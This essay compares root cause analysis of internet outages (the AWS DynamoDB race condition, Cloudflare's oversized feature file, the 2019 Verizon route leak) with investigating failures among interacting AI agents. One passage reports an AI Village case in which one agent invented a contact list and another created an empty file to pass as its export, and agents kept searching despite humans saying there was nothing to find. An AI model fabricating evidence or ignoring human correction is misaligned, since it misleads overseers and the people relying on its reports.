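# Investigating failures among interacting AI agents, using root cause analysis of internet outages as a model

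## Outages, agents and the search for a cause

Root cause analysis is the practice of working backwards from a failure to the conditions that produced it, so that someone can change them. Internet companies do this often. When a faulty routing message or a bad address record takes services offline, engineers reconstruct the sequence of events and write a postmortem, an account of the incident's timeline, causes and planned repairs. Companies have also begun to give work to AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks over many steps, and some of these agents now interact. When several agents act, harm follows, and no agent's own record explains it, how far can the methods engineers use on outages help an investigator?

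*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, outlines how to investigate an agent incident. The investigator asks what inputs the system received, what outputs it produced and what the agent decided in between. For a single agent, the answers are mostly in one place. When several agents interact, one agent's output becomes another's input, and the information is spread among them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three ways attribution (naming the agent, step or condition that caused an outcome) can then fail. The record may have gaps, it may be complete but leave the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no such step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. The report treats the first two cases as problems of record-keeping.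 That seems right for gaps, but an investigator who has a complete record and still can't find the step needs a way to test guesses, which more logging won't provide.

### Routes, names and control software

The internet is a collection of separately run networks. Its routing standard, *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), calls each one an autonomous system, classically defined as a set of routers (the machines that pass data towards its destination) under a single technical administration. The networks work out where each address lies by exchanging messages under the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, since there is no central map.

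A network announces to its neighbours a block of addresses it can reach. Each neighbour compares the announcement with any other routes it has to the same block and picks one according to its own policy. If it passes the chosen route on, it adds itself to the list of networks along the path, which routers use to discard routes that loop. A network that can no longer reach the block withdraws the route or announces a replacement. If the connection between two routers closes, all the routes they had announced to each other lapse. The basic protocol does not check whether the original announcement was true, so a mistaken one can spread as easily as a correct one.

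People use names, however, and routers need numerical addresses. The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates between them. In the early internet, one office kept all the names in a single file that every machine copied, which became unworkable as the network grew. *Domain Names* (Mockapetris, 1987) described the replacement. Each organisation looks after the records for its own names on machines called name servers. A program on the user's side, the resolver, follows referrals from server to server until it gets an answer. Servers and resolvers keep copies of the records they receive for as long as each record's owner allows, and if a refresh fails, they usually keep using the old copy. Errors and corrections can therefore reach users gradually. Two people may get different answers for the same name at the same moment, and users may still see symptoms after the fault has been repaired.

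Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, also divide their systems into a data plane and a control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains this division for Amazon Web Services, the largest of these companies. The data plane provides the service itself, such as running a virtual machine, fetching a stored file or answering a DNS query. The control plane makes changes, such as launching a new virtual machine. To do that, it must find a physical host with room, allocate a network connection, prepare storage, issue credentials and apply the security rules, among other things. Because its work involves so many steps, the control plane is statistically more likely to fail than the data plane. It also writes settings that the data plane depends on, which is why a fault in the automation that managed AWS's DNS records could disrupt so many services in October 2025.

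### What an agent has in front of it

An agent is a program built on a language model that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. The tools may be a web browser, a company database or a payment account. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts this with a conventional workflow, in which programmers set the steps in advance. An agent's next step depends on the result of the last one, so an investigator can't determine the sequence of steps by reading the code.

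At each step, the model works from what the surrounding software gives it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists these inputs as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's task, and whatever the tools have returned. It gives the example of a customer-support agent that bases its advice on a shopper's past orders. When the order database refuses a request because it has received too many, the agent gives generic advice instead. In another example, a coding agent leaves a bug in place because the software around the model didn't show it all the error messages. Someone who saw only the final answer would blame both failures on the model's poor judgement. Investigators therefore need the exact material the model had at that step, which may leave out much that was true or that the company had on file.

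A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another, whether they have one owner or several. The simplest link between them is a message. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents that produce a financial report. Agent A assigns the work and writes the summary, B searches for news and company filings, C extracts the figures from the filings, and D analyses the trends. If C copies a revenue figure wrongly, the report will be wrong even if D's arithmetic is correct and A summarises the result accurately.

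Agents can also affect each other without communicating. When two agents bid in the same market, each changes the price for the other. Agents that share a daily allowance for an online tool can use it up, which stalls every agent's task, even for those that used the tool little.

Shared files are another such channel, and Reid and colleagues describe a case from 2025. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name made it look like an export of the list, instead of reporting that the list was missing. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, even though humans repeatedly told them there was nothing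 to find. Anyone who read only a later agent's log would see a fairly sensible inference from a real file.

Systems of interacting AI agents were still uncommon in ordinary business in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues concluded from consultations with industry that organisations rarely connected agents by design, though some coding tools split a job among worker agents, and office agents could encounter each other in shared documents and calendars. Investigators therefore have few real incidents to learn from, which is a good reason to borrow from the study of internet outages, where there are many.

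### Words for causes

An office with bad wiring illustrates several things people mean by "cause". Years ago, an electrician put two rooms on one circuit. One January morning, the boiler is broken and the staff in both rooms have brought in fan heaters. Someone switches on a kettle, the breaker trips, and everyone on the circuit loses unsaved work. They carry their heaters next door, where the extra load trips the next breaker, and so on down the corridor.

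The kettle is the trigger, the event that set off the incident at that moment. The wiring is a latent defect, an existing fault that did no harm until a trigger exposed it. Carrying the heaters next door is an amplifier, a mechanism that spreads or prolongs a failure. A close equivalent in computer systems is the automatic retry, in which a program resends a failed request and adds load to a system that is already overloaded. The row of tripped breakers is a cascade, in which one part's fault makes other parts fail in turn.

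The broken boiler is a contributing factor. The international rules on aviation accident investigation, quoted in *Removal of causes in final reports* by the pilots' federation IFALPA, define a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. Under those rules, calling something a contributing factor or a cause does not imply blame.

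The root cause is the cause a report names as the one to fix. The tenants would probably name the wiring and the landlord the heaters. People disagree about whether a failure always has a single root cause, among agents as well as in offices. *DCFA* (2026), an automated attribution method, instructs a language model to find the "single decisive root-cause event", whereas *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), a review of how companies run agents, warns that one anomaly can have several intertwined root causes.

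Google's engineers record an outage's trigger and root causes in separate fields. Google's *Example Postmortem* illustrates this with an invented outage of a Shakespeare search engine. The trigger is a sudden rise in traffic after a new sonnet is discovered. The root causes are the exceptional load combined with a bug that leaks a little of the server's resources whenever someone searches for a word not found in Shakespeare's works. Such searches are normally too rare for anyone to notice the leak, but the sonnet contains a new word, and users search for it in large numbers.

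The distinction between trigger and root cause matters in real incidents too. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* tallies a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. Releasing new software or configuration triggered 68% of the outages. The most common root causes were software faults (41%), failures of the development process (20%) and complex system behaviour (17%). An engineer who stopped at the trigger would undo the latest change but could leave the underlying defect in place to cause another outage.

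### A hypothetical order of tomatoes

In a made-up incident among three companies, a retailer needs 100,000 tins of tomatoes and leaves the purchase to its buying agent. The supplier sells tomatoes in trays of ten tins, so the right order is 10,000 trays. The buying agent misreads the pack size as one tin and orders 100,000 trays, which is a million tins.

The supplier has its own agent to handle orders. Its instructions are to compare each order with the customer's earlier ones and to hold anything unusually large for a person to look at. This time it skips the check and confirms the order. A freight company's agent receives the confirmed order, works out the weight, and books twenty lorries where two would have been enough. The lorries arrive at a warehouse that has no room for them.

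Each company opens its own log. The retailer's log shows a request for 100,000 tins, an order for 100,000 units and a confirmation. The supplier's shows a correctly filled-in order from a known customer and an acceptance. The missing check left no entry because it never happened. The freight company's log shows an agent doing its job as intended. To see that the quantity was wrong, somebody has to compare the retailer's request with the supplier's price list, and no agent's log contains both with the correct interpretation of the pack size.

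### The case for outages as a model, and some doubts

Much of this would look familiar to a network engineer, whose systems also run automatically and act faster than anyone can watch. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes the routine removal of one rack of machines, during which a bug in the maintenance automation and weak limits on its speed took thousands of working servers offline at once. Ownership is also divided. BGP and DNS let organisations that don't control each other work together, and a mistake at one can become a problem for the rest.

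Engineers also have detailed records. In the Shakespeare example, the timeline is almost minute by minute, and 24 minutes into the outage a developer finds the leak in the server logs and confirms it against the code. The equivalent for agents is the trace, a linked record of the messages, decisions and tool calls in one run. Internet companies also often publish what went wrong, and AI developers have begun to do the same. Anthropic, for example, has published a postmortem on three bugs that intermittently degraded its model Claude's answers.

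The comparison is doubtful in three places. First, agents choose their actions partly at random. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually draws from those probabilities, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs. *A Survey on AgentOps* concludes that engineers can't rely on isolated, deterministic fixes, and that correcting one agent often shifts the behaviour of others. The difference is partly one of degree, since large computer networks don't repeat themselves exactly either, and an outcome can depend on which of two messages arrives first. But the developer in the Shakespeare example could point to a faulty piece of code, whereas the buying agent may have no faulty line and just a tendency to misread pack sizes occasionally.

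Agents also act on the meaning of language, whereas a BGP message has fixed fields with fixed definitions. Agents from different companies may exchange free text. Reid and colleagues warn that even when agents fill in forms, a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean one thing to the sender and another to the receiver. Each agent then acts correctly on its own reading and neither log shows an error, as with the order for tomatoes, which was valid in every field.

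The agents' owners may also have opposed interests. Network operators compete too, but during an outage nearly everyone wants traffic restored. The retailer and the supplier both wanted a sale, but once a million tins are standing in the yard, each is better off if the other's agent was at fault, and each holds a log that the other can't see. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies agree in advance, in their contracts, whose interpretation of a disputed exchange will count. Otherwise the recovery can stall while each side insists that its own agent acted correctly.

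## Reports on outages inside one company

Like a medical case report, a postmortem describes the symptoms, tests and diagnosis of one event in detail, but it can't show how common such events are. When an outage starts inside one company, though, the investigators have more freedom than most doctors because their employer owns every machine and every log. They can stop a program, restore an old file and watch what happens. Whoever investigates the tomato order, by contrast, has three logs in three companies and no authority over two of the agents. An outage inside one company is about the easiest case for root cause analysis, so any trouble the method has here will probably also arise with agents.

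### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database that many customers and AWS services depend on. The following account comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, and all times are Pacific.

DynamoDB receives its traffic through a large fleet of load balancers, machines that share out requests among servers. AWS needs hundreds of thousands of DNS records to direct customers to them, and two programs keep those records up to date. The DNS Planner watches the load balancers and periodically writes a plan, which lists the load balancers for each of the service's addresses and how much traffic each load balancer should get. The DNS Enactor carries out the plan by changing the records. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate groups of data centres, so losing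 one doesn't stop the updates.

An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. It then works through the addresses one by one, and if another Enactor is updating an address, it tries again. When it finishes, it deletes any plans much older than its own.

Shortly before 11:48 pm on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. AWS doesn't number the plans, but suppose this Enactor was applying plan 100, which had been the newest when it checked. Meanwhile, the Planner produced dozens more, and a second Enactor quickly applied plan 150 everywhere and began deleting old plans. At that moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote plan 100 over plan 150. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted plan 100 because it was far too old, which left the main address with an empty DNS record. The deletion also prevented every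 Enactor from applying further plans, so people had to repair the system by hand.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. Each Enactor followed its instructions. The slow one relied on a check that had since become outdated, and the fast one removed a plan that should no longer have been in use. AI agents could easily do the same, for example by looking up a stock level, spending ten minutes on other tasks and then placing an order without checking again.

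AWS's engineers had identified the DNS records as the source by 12:38 am, fifty minutes in. By 1:15 am, temporary measures let some internal services reach DynamoDB. The engineers restored all the records by 2:25 am, and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as stored copies of the bad record expired. DynamoDB had been unreachable for less than three hours, but the disruption as a whole lasted until 2:20 pm, almost twelve hours after the DNS repair.

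Most of that time went on EC2, which rents out virtual machines. A program that AWS calls the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical server, which is a temporary record that the server is under its control. It renews the lease by checking on the server every few minutes, and the check needs DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, the leases ran out one after another. Virtual machines that were already running continued as normal, but EC2 won't start a new one on a server without a lease.

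When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 am, the lease manager tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many servers that the attempts timed out before it could complete them. It queued each failed attempt to be retried and soon stopped making progress, a state AWS calls congestive collapse. Repairing DynamoDB didn't end the collapse because the overload now sustained itself. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, after trying several other fixes, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the lease manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease.

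The next backlog was in Network Manager, the program that sends new virtual machines their network settings. It had hours of delayed changes to deliver, and by 6:21 am it was falling behind. New machines started but couldn't communicate until their settings arrived. Delivery times returned to normal at 10:36 am, and engineers finished lifting the limits they had placed on requests at 1:50 pm.

The half-connected machines also disrupted the load balancers that AWS's customers use. A separate system runs health checks on each load balancer and removes it from DNS if it fails. This system had begun bringing new virtual machines into service before their network settings arrived, so working equipment alternately failed and passed its checks, and load balancers kept dropping out of DNS and coming back. The constant changes overloaded the checking system, and its delays triggered an automatic failover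 that removed more capacity. At 9:36 am engineers switched the failover off, which let all the healthy load balancers return. They turned it back on at 2:09 pm.

| Role in the outage | What it was | Repairs AWS announced |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One Enactor ran very late while another applied a newer plan and began its clean-up | None aimed at the delay itself, which AWS doesn't explain |
| Latent defect | Enactors checked a plan's age only once, and the clean-up could delete a plan in use | Switch off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until the race condition is fixed; add protection against incorrect plans |
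| Amplifiers | Repeated lease renewals; the backlog of network settings; health checks that removed working load balancers | Limit new work according to the length of the queue; cap the capacity that one load balancer can lose in a failover |
| Missing safeguards | No automatic repair of the empty record; no recovery procedure for the lease manager | Test the lease manager's recovery at scale |

AWS names the race condition as the root cause, and without it this outage would not have happened. However, the lease manager would presumably have collapsed after any equally long loss of DynamoDB, so AWS's list of repairs goes well beyond DNS.

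A smaller failure that night may be more instructive for people who work with agents. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as designed. Its programmers had also designed it to skip a system that supplies account data if that system stopped responding. Instead, the system returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Faulty agents also tend to give wrong answers, which a check for missing responses would not catch.

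### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks on them. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many of those sites began to see error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed postmortem the same day, with times in UTC.

One of Cloudflare's products, Bot Management, scores every request by how likely it is to be automated. The scoring model reads a file of "features", the traits it should take into account. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines so that the model can keep up with new bots. To build the file, a program queries a database for a list of columns. At 11:05 engineers began to change the database's permissions so that users could see the details of a second set of tables, which they already had implicit access to. The program's query didn't specify which set of tables to use, so it began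 to return columns from both. The file filled up with duplicates and roughly doubled in size.

The proxy, the software that handles each request, reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit probably seemed generous. When the oversized file arrived, the newer version of the proxy met an error that its code didn't handle, and crashed. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, and customers who had chosen to block bots turned away genuine visitors. (Cloudflare's numbers don't quite add up, since twice 60 is well under 200. Either the file grew by more than that or it normally held more than 60 entries.)

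The engineers first suspected an attack, with fairly good reason. The errors came and went, which Cloudflare describes as very unusual for an internal fault. The company's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, also went down, so some of the team thought somebody was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own systems. A recent run of very large attacks had also flooded networks with traffic. The first visible symptom was slow responses from a storage service called Workers KV, and until 13:05 the team tried to restore that service by managing traffic and limiting accounts.

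The errors came and went because Cloudflare was changing the permissions gradually. If the query ran on a part of the database that already had the change, it produced a bad file; otherwise, it produced a good one. The network could therefore switch between failing and working every five minutes. Once the change reached every part, all the files were bad and the failure became constant. The status page's failure was a coincidence, though Cloudflare doesn't explain what caused it.

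By 13:37 the team was confident that the file had caused the outage. The postmortem doesn't mention what drew their attention to the file, but it does describe the test that confirmed this. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files, tried an older one and saw the system recover. They sent a good file to the whole network, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing. Replacing a configuration file would not have ended an attack. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Cloudflare, also points to the servers, which were returning errors over network paths that still worked. That is weaker evidence, since an attack can overload servers too.

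Two things made the outage worse. Cloudflare's debugging software automatically added information to every unhandled error, and with so many errors it used a large share of the machines' processing power. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts slowed the customer dashboard until about 15:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

### Investigators without their tools

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that during routine maintenance, someone had run a command to measure the spare capacity of its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An auditing program should have blocked the command but had a bug.

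Facebook's DNS servers withdraw their own BGP routes if they can't reach the data centres, since this usually means their own connection is bad. In this outage, they all lost contact and withdrew their routes. The servers still worked, but nobody on the internet could find them. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes the DNS failure as the first symptom its engineers, watching from outside, saw of a larger problem.

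Many of Facebook's tools for investigating outages also needed DNS, and the engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the network. The company had to send people to the buildings, where locks and access rules meant to keep out intruders slowed them down. They could confirm the cause only once they were inside.

In 2025, AWS also had to repair internal tools before it could proceed with its recovery. *AutoARTS*, a study by Dogga, Bansal and colleagues of incidents at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, describes a team that could not see its measurements because it kept them alongside the service that had failed. The same could happen to anyone who stores agents' traces in a database that the agents can overload or overwrite.

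### How engineers write a postmortem

The investigation starts during the outage. For *Failures and Fixes* (2020), researchers interviewed eight engineers about fifteen incidents and then checked their findings against fifteen published reports. Responders looked through recent code changes, among other things. That is a sensible place to begin, since new software or configuration triggered most of the outages in Google's sample, but it doesn't always help. Cloudflare had made the change that caused its outage less than half an hour before the first errors, and its engineers still spent more than an hour and a half on other explanations. AWS mentions no recent change; an unlucky delay exposed a defect that was already in place.

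Engineers also assemble a timeline from logs, alerts and chat messages. Even within one company, the times may not agree. Cloudflare dates the start of its outage to 11:20 in one place and 11:28 in another. AWS puts the first failures to launch containers (packaged programs that run on its servers) at 11:45 pm, three minutes before the DNS record went empty. Taken literally, these times put the effect before its cause, though this may only reflect how different teams group their measurements. Investigators who combine the logs of agents at three companies should expect worse discrepancies.

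Investigators then need to test the suspected cause, and restoring the last version that worked is often the quickest way. This test shows that the change made a difference, but Cloudflare's engineers still had to examine the query and the new permissions to work out why the file was bad. The test also relied on the proxy treating the same file the same way each time, whereas an agent may respond differently to the same input.

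The people involved write the report, called a postmortem, afterwards. According to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), it should include the timeline, the root causes, a measure of the impact, what worked and what didn't, and the repairs, preferably with a named person responsible for each. Google expects a postmortem after any loss of data, after downtime beyond a set threshold, or when an on-call engineer has to intervene.

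Microsoft's reports also include the "five whys", in which the author asks why the failure happened, then why that cause arose, and so on. For the Cloudflare outage, the first few answers are easy. The sites failed because the proxy crashed, the proxy crashed because the file was too big, and the file was too big because the query returned duplicates. The author could then ask why the engineers changed the permissions without testing the query, or why the proxy crashed when it could have kept the previous file. Both questions lead to a useful repair, and the method gives no reason to prefer one answer as the root cause.

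Many companies make the review blameless, which means it describes what people did and knew at the time without treating mistakes as misconduct. Engineers who fear punishment have a reason to leave out their own part, which is often the most important evidence. Google credits the practice with making its systems more reliable. Its reasoning is plausible, but it is judging from experience, without a comparison group. Blameless reviews are also easier to arrange within one company, because the employer can promise not to punish anyone. The retailer has made no such promise to the supplier whose agent skipped the check on the tomato order.

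Google (2017) warns that a company that doesn't finish the repairs listed in its outage report is implicitly accepting a repeat of the same outage.

### How often the reports name a cause

In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) studied 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015, using 1,247 news stories and public postmortem reports. They could find no cause for 355 of the outages (59%). The most common known causes were upgrades (16%), network failures (15%), software bugs (15%) and configuration errors (10%). Only 24% of the descriptions included how engineers had fixed the problem.

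*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) covers cloud companies' own incident notices from 2020. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud gave no root cause in about 46% of their notices. AWS gave a root cause for only 2.1% of its events, so its long account of the October 2025 outage is unusual for the company. When the companies did name a cause, it was most often a configuration error.

A more recent collection, *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), contains 950 public reports from five cloud services, and 911 of them state a cause. That share is much higher, but it is not comparable because the researchers had already excluded the many reports that said little more than that the problem was over. They had also excluded three companies entirely because most of their reports gave too little detail.

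A stated cause may also explain very little. One report in the collection attributes Gmail delays in April 2022 to a configuration change that "adversely affected how Gmail manages traffic". An engineer elsewhere would learn little from this except to be careful with configuration changes.

Internal reports are more detailed. Dogga's team at Microsoft spent more than four person-years studying 2,051 serious Azure incidents, with access to the engineers and their discussions. Over 75% of the incidents had more than one contributing factor, and the average was about 3.6. In one example, a customer sent a service 60 times the load it was built for. The report's original author could choose only one label and chose the load. Dogga's team also found that neither side limited the rate of requests, the code that handled the resulting errors failed to release resources, and no alert warned anyone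 in time. They point out that fixing any one of several of these factors would have prevented the outage, so a team that knows them all can choose the easiest fix.

The same researchers checked a sample of 1,241 reports and judged that 29% of the root-cause labels the engineers had chosen were wrong, even though the engineers worked at the company and had its records. This was partly because the list of labels was long and had overlapping entries, such as "Network" and "Datacenter - Network". In a much larger sample, engineers had labelled about a fifth of incidents "Other".

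The studies also disagree about the leading cause. Upgrades came first in the study by Gunawi's team, configuration errors in the *Cloud Uptime Archive* and faulty software at Google, while the Microsoft researchers most often found a missing alert, in 34% of incidents. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between companies and years, but much of it probably comes from the categories. Cloudflare's outage, for example, could count as a configuration error, an upgrade, a bug or a missing test. A missing alert will turn up often if researchers ask what could have limited the harm as well as what started it. A count of causes is useful to a company that applies one scheme to its own incidents over several years, but it is a poor guide to what causes outages in general. Anyone who compiles the first such table for AI agents will face the same problem with fewer cases.

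### What a company leaves out

AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an incident has broad and significant effects on customers, and it has listed 18 since 2011. Tran's team admired how thorough these summaries were but left AWS out of the collection because there were too few. The list doesn't include incidents that a safeguard stopped in time. The Enactors may have raced each other before without causing harm, and outsiders can't know how often.

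Other companies publish less. *The Cloud's Cloudy Moment* (2013), an early survey of cloud outages, reported that some causes remained unknown partly because providers refused to share technical details. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2020* (2020) says that managers increasingly avoid discussing causes in public, and that some make their suppliers sign confidentiality agreements. The institute often sees full root cause reports, but always under agreements that prevent it from discussing them.

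A company that investigates itself also decides how much to explain. The ISP Column (2021) judged Facebook's first statement in 2021 largely uninformative and less useful than a news story that quoted an anonymous employee. The second statement was much better. But when Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the auditing program that should have blocked the command, the company had nothing to add to its post. AWS likewise never explains why the first Enactor was slow, although the whole sequence depended on that delay.

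Outsiders can check some of this. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) reports a loss of data at the edge of AWS's network from about 11:49 pm Pacific time, which fits AWS's starting time of 11:48. It also clearly describes the race between the Enactors, which nobody outside AWS could have observed, but that description comes from AWS's summary and adds no independent support.

Knowing the outcome also changes what investigators find. On the day of the outage, ThousandEyes dated the trouble to about 12:55 am and reported no network events alongside it. Four days later, with AWS's summary available, it dated the first symptom more than an hour earlier and described it as a network problem. The later version may well be more accurate, but the measurements were the same on both days, and someone who knew where to look found something in them that had not seemed worth reporting before.

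Tran and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used public reports to test whether language models could work out the causes of outages. Some summaries gave away the cause because their writers already knew it, so the researchers had to remove the sentences that revealed it. Real investigators have no such hints, and they need to know which explanations looked good at the time but turned out to be wrong. Cloudflare's postmortem is unusually helpful because it includes the team's messages about a possible attack. AWS describes its engineers' efforts to revive the lease manager between 2:25 and 4:14 am only as "attempting multiple mitigation steps". Another company facing the same kind of collapse would want to know what those steps were, at least to avoid repeating them.

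## Tracing routing failures across many networks

AWS's engineers could read every log they needed because AWS owned the machines. Nobody owns the whole internet, and *Analysis of a Route Leak* (Huston, 2025) notes that no single entity is responsible for its routing and that a network needs no permission to join. Outsiders can still sometimes trace a failure quickly. On 24 June 2019, a routing mistake in Pennsylvania cut off part of Cloudflare's traffic. Less than four hours after it began, Toonk had explained on a network operators' mailing list which networks were involved and in what order (*CloudFlare issues?*, 2019).

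### What counts as a route leak

A network typically has customers, which pay it to carry their traffic; providers, which it pays; and peers, with which it exchanges traffic directly, usually for free. It announces its customers' routes to everyone, since they pay to reach the whole internet. It should pass on the routes it learns from providers and peers only to its customers. Otherwise it carries traffic between two outside networks, often without the capacity to do so.

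*Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines a route leak as the propagation of routing announcements "beyond their intended scope". In a leak, a network passes on a route it has learned, against the intended policy of the sender, the receiver or a network earlier on the path. One of the paper's six types is the hairpin turn, in which a network with two providers passes routes from one to the other. Another is the accidental leak of routes that a network meant to use only internally. The June 2019 leak had features of both.

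The definition depends on what each network intended, which BGP messages don't include. An investigator has to infer the intent from the networks' usual business relationships or from what they have registered in public databases.

### From DQE to Verizon

DQE Communications, a regional internet provider, used a route optimiser, software that spreads traffic over a network's links. It can do this by splitting a block of addresses in two so that each half can take a different link. Cloudflare had announced a block of 4,096 addresses, written as 104.20.0.0/20. The number after the slash is how many leading binary digits the addresses share, so a larger number means a smaller block. The optimiser split this block into 104.20.0.0/21 and 104.20.8.0/21, each with 2,048 addresses. If a router has routes to both a block and a smaller block inside it, it uses the smaller block's route for the addresses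 they share, even if that path is much longer.

DQE announced the split routes to a customer, the metals manufacturer Allegheny Technologies, which also bought internet access from Verizon. Allegheny passed the routes on to Verizon, which announced them to its customers and to other large networks. Traffic for Cloudflare, Amazon, Facebook and many others was then directed to Allegheny's internet connection, which couldn't carry it.

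Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet*, published the same day, put the loss at about 15% of the company's global traffic at the worst point. Cloudflare is the only source for that figure, but Henthorn-Iwane (2019), in *Cloudflare Users Burned by Internet Routing Pile-Up*, reported ThousandEyes measurements showing severe packet loss for users in the United States, Canada and Britain trying to reach a site behind Cloudflare.

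Henthorn-Iwane also worked out where the split routes came from. The wider internet first received them from Allegheny, but Allegheny normally announced a single small block and had no reason to divide Cloudflare's addresses. Its only other provider was DQE, the kind of company that might use an optimiser. In the mailing-list discussion, Snijders (2019) reported that DQE was on the customer list of Noction, which makes an optimiser. Noction's *Incident response* later confirmed that its product had generated the routes.

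The trigger is less certain. Qrator's *How difficult is it to disrupt a service nowadays* says the leak started because Allegheny's filters were somehow lost when its connection to Verizon came back after several minutes of downtime. Snijders suspected that Allegheny had just set up a new circuit. Either would explain the leak's timing, but none of the three networks has published the router logs that could confirm the cause.

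Cloudflare couldn't undo a change on another network's router, so its engineers had to phone and email DQE and Verizon. It was early morning on the US East Coast, and they had trouble reaching either company. They finally reached someone at DQE who could stop the announcements to Allegheny, and the leak ended after about two hours. Verizon still hadn't replied more than eight hours after the incident.

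### If one network had behaved properly

An investigator can ask of each network whether the outage would have happened if that network alone had done its job.

| Network | What it did | If it alone had behaved properly |
|---|---|---|
| DQE | Announced its split routes to a customer | Probably a smaller outage, since Allegheny would still have leaked ordinary routes |
| Allegheny | Passed one provider's routes to its other provider | No leak |
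| Verizon | Accepted routes to thousands of other networks from a metals company | The leak would have stopped at Verizon |
| Any one network beyond Verizon | Accepted or rejected the routes from Verizon | Protection for that network and its customers only |

The answer for DQE is the hardest to establish. Henthorn-Iwane found that some of Cloudflare's ordinary, unsplit routes had leaked too, including one to a block of about a million addresses. Sriram and colleagues explain that hairpin leaks often succeed because a provider prefers its customer's route to a block over a peer's route to the same block. So Verizon would probably have sent some traffic through Allegheny even without the optimiser. But routers elsewhere would have compared the leaked route with the normal one, and many would have kept the normal one.

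The leak required the failures at both Allegheny and Verizon, so repairing either would have prevented it. Verizon could have limited how many routes it accepted from Allegheny, or checked them against the public routing registries, where networks list the routes they expect to announce. A simpler check would have been to reject any customer route whose path included another of the world's largest networks, because a metals company has no reason to carry traffic between two such networks.

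This test doesn't show how to divide the blame. Cloudflare focused on Verizon and could explain the missing filters only as "sloppiness or laziness". Noction replied that all three networks had filtered inadequately and that splitting blocks was common practice. Snijders saw a cascade of failures in both processes and technology, though he thought it would be easy to call the optimiser the root cause.

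Tom Beecher, who worked for a company Verizon had acquired but not on Verizon's network, asked the mailing list how anyone knew that Verizon had no filter. Verizon might have had one that was misconfigured or that another change had broken. Holly (2019) answered that a filter that doesn't work doesn't exist. That answer is enough to decide whether Verizon could have stopped the leak, but Beecher's question matters for the repair, because a company whose filter broke needs to find out why nobody noticed, while one that never had filters needs to install them.

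### What the public collectors record

The outside evidence came largely from route collectors. A collector is a computer that connects to volunteer networks as a neighbouring router would and stores the BGP messages they send, but carries no traffic. The best-known public collections are RouteViews, run by the University of Oregon, and RIPE RIS, run by the internet registry for Europe and nearby regions. A typical record gives the time, the network that supplied the message, the block of addresses, the path and any tags networks have attached.

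Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, shows how an investigator can use these records. Levy worked for Cloudflare but took the routing records from RIPE's public archive, and published the commands so that readers could repeat the analysis. The first step was to download a day's announcements for Cloudflare's network, which came to 691,318 records. Levy then kept those in which Verizon and Allegheny appeared next to each other on the path. That left 204,568 records, covering 101 different blocks. The first and last timestamps dated the leak to between 10:34:25 and 12:38:54 UTC. (An earlier version of the article listed only 20 blocks because of a mistyped option in one command.)

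The paths consistently ran from Cloudflare through Level 3 or Cogent, two of its providers, to DQE, Allegheny and Verizon, and then to the networks that had accepted the routes from Verizon. Levy considered the step from DQE to Allegheny not yet technically a leak, because the two companies might have had a private agreement, but passing the routes on through Verizon clearly was one. The registry entry listing the networks that DQE and its customers were expected to announce didn't include Cloudflare, so a filter built from that entry would have rejected the routes. Levy could therefore show, without seeing Verizon's configuration, that Verizon hadn't applied such a filter.

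Telia, NTT and AT&T did not appear among the networks that had passed the routes on. Their absence alone is weak evidence that they rejected the routes, since a collector can easily miss a network. But all three were known to reject routes with this kind of path, and a graph of AT&T's traffic with Cloudflare showed no disturbance that morning.

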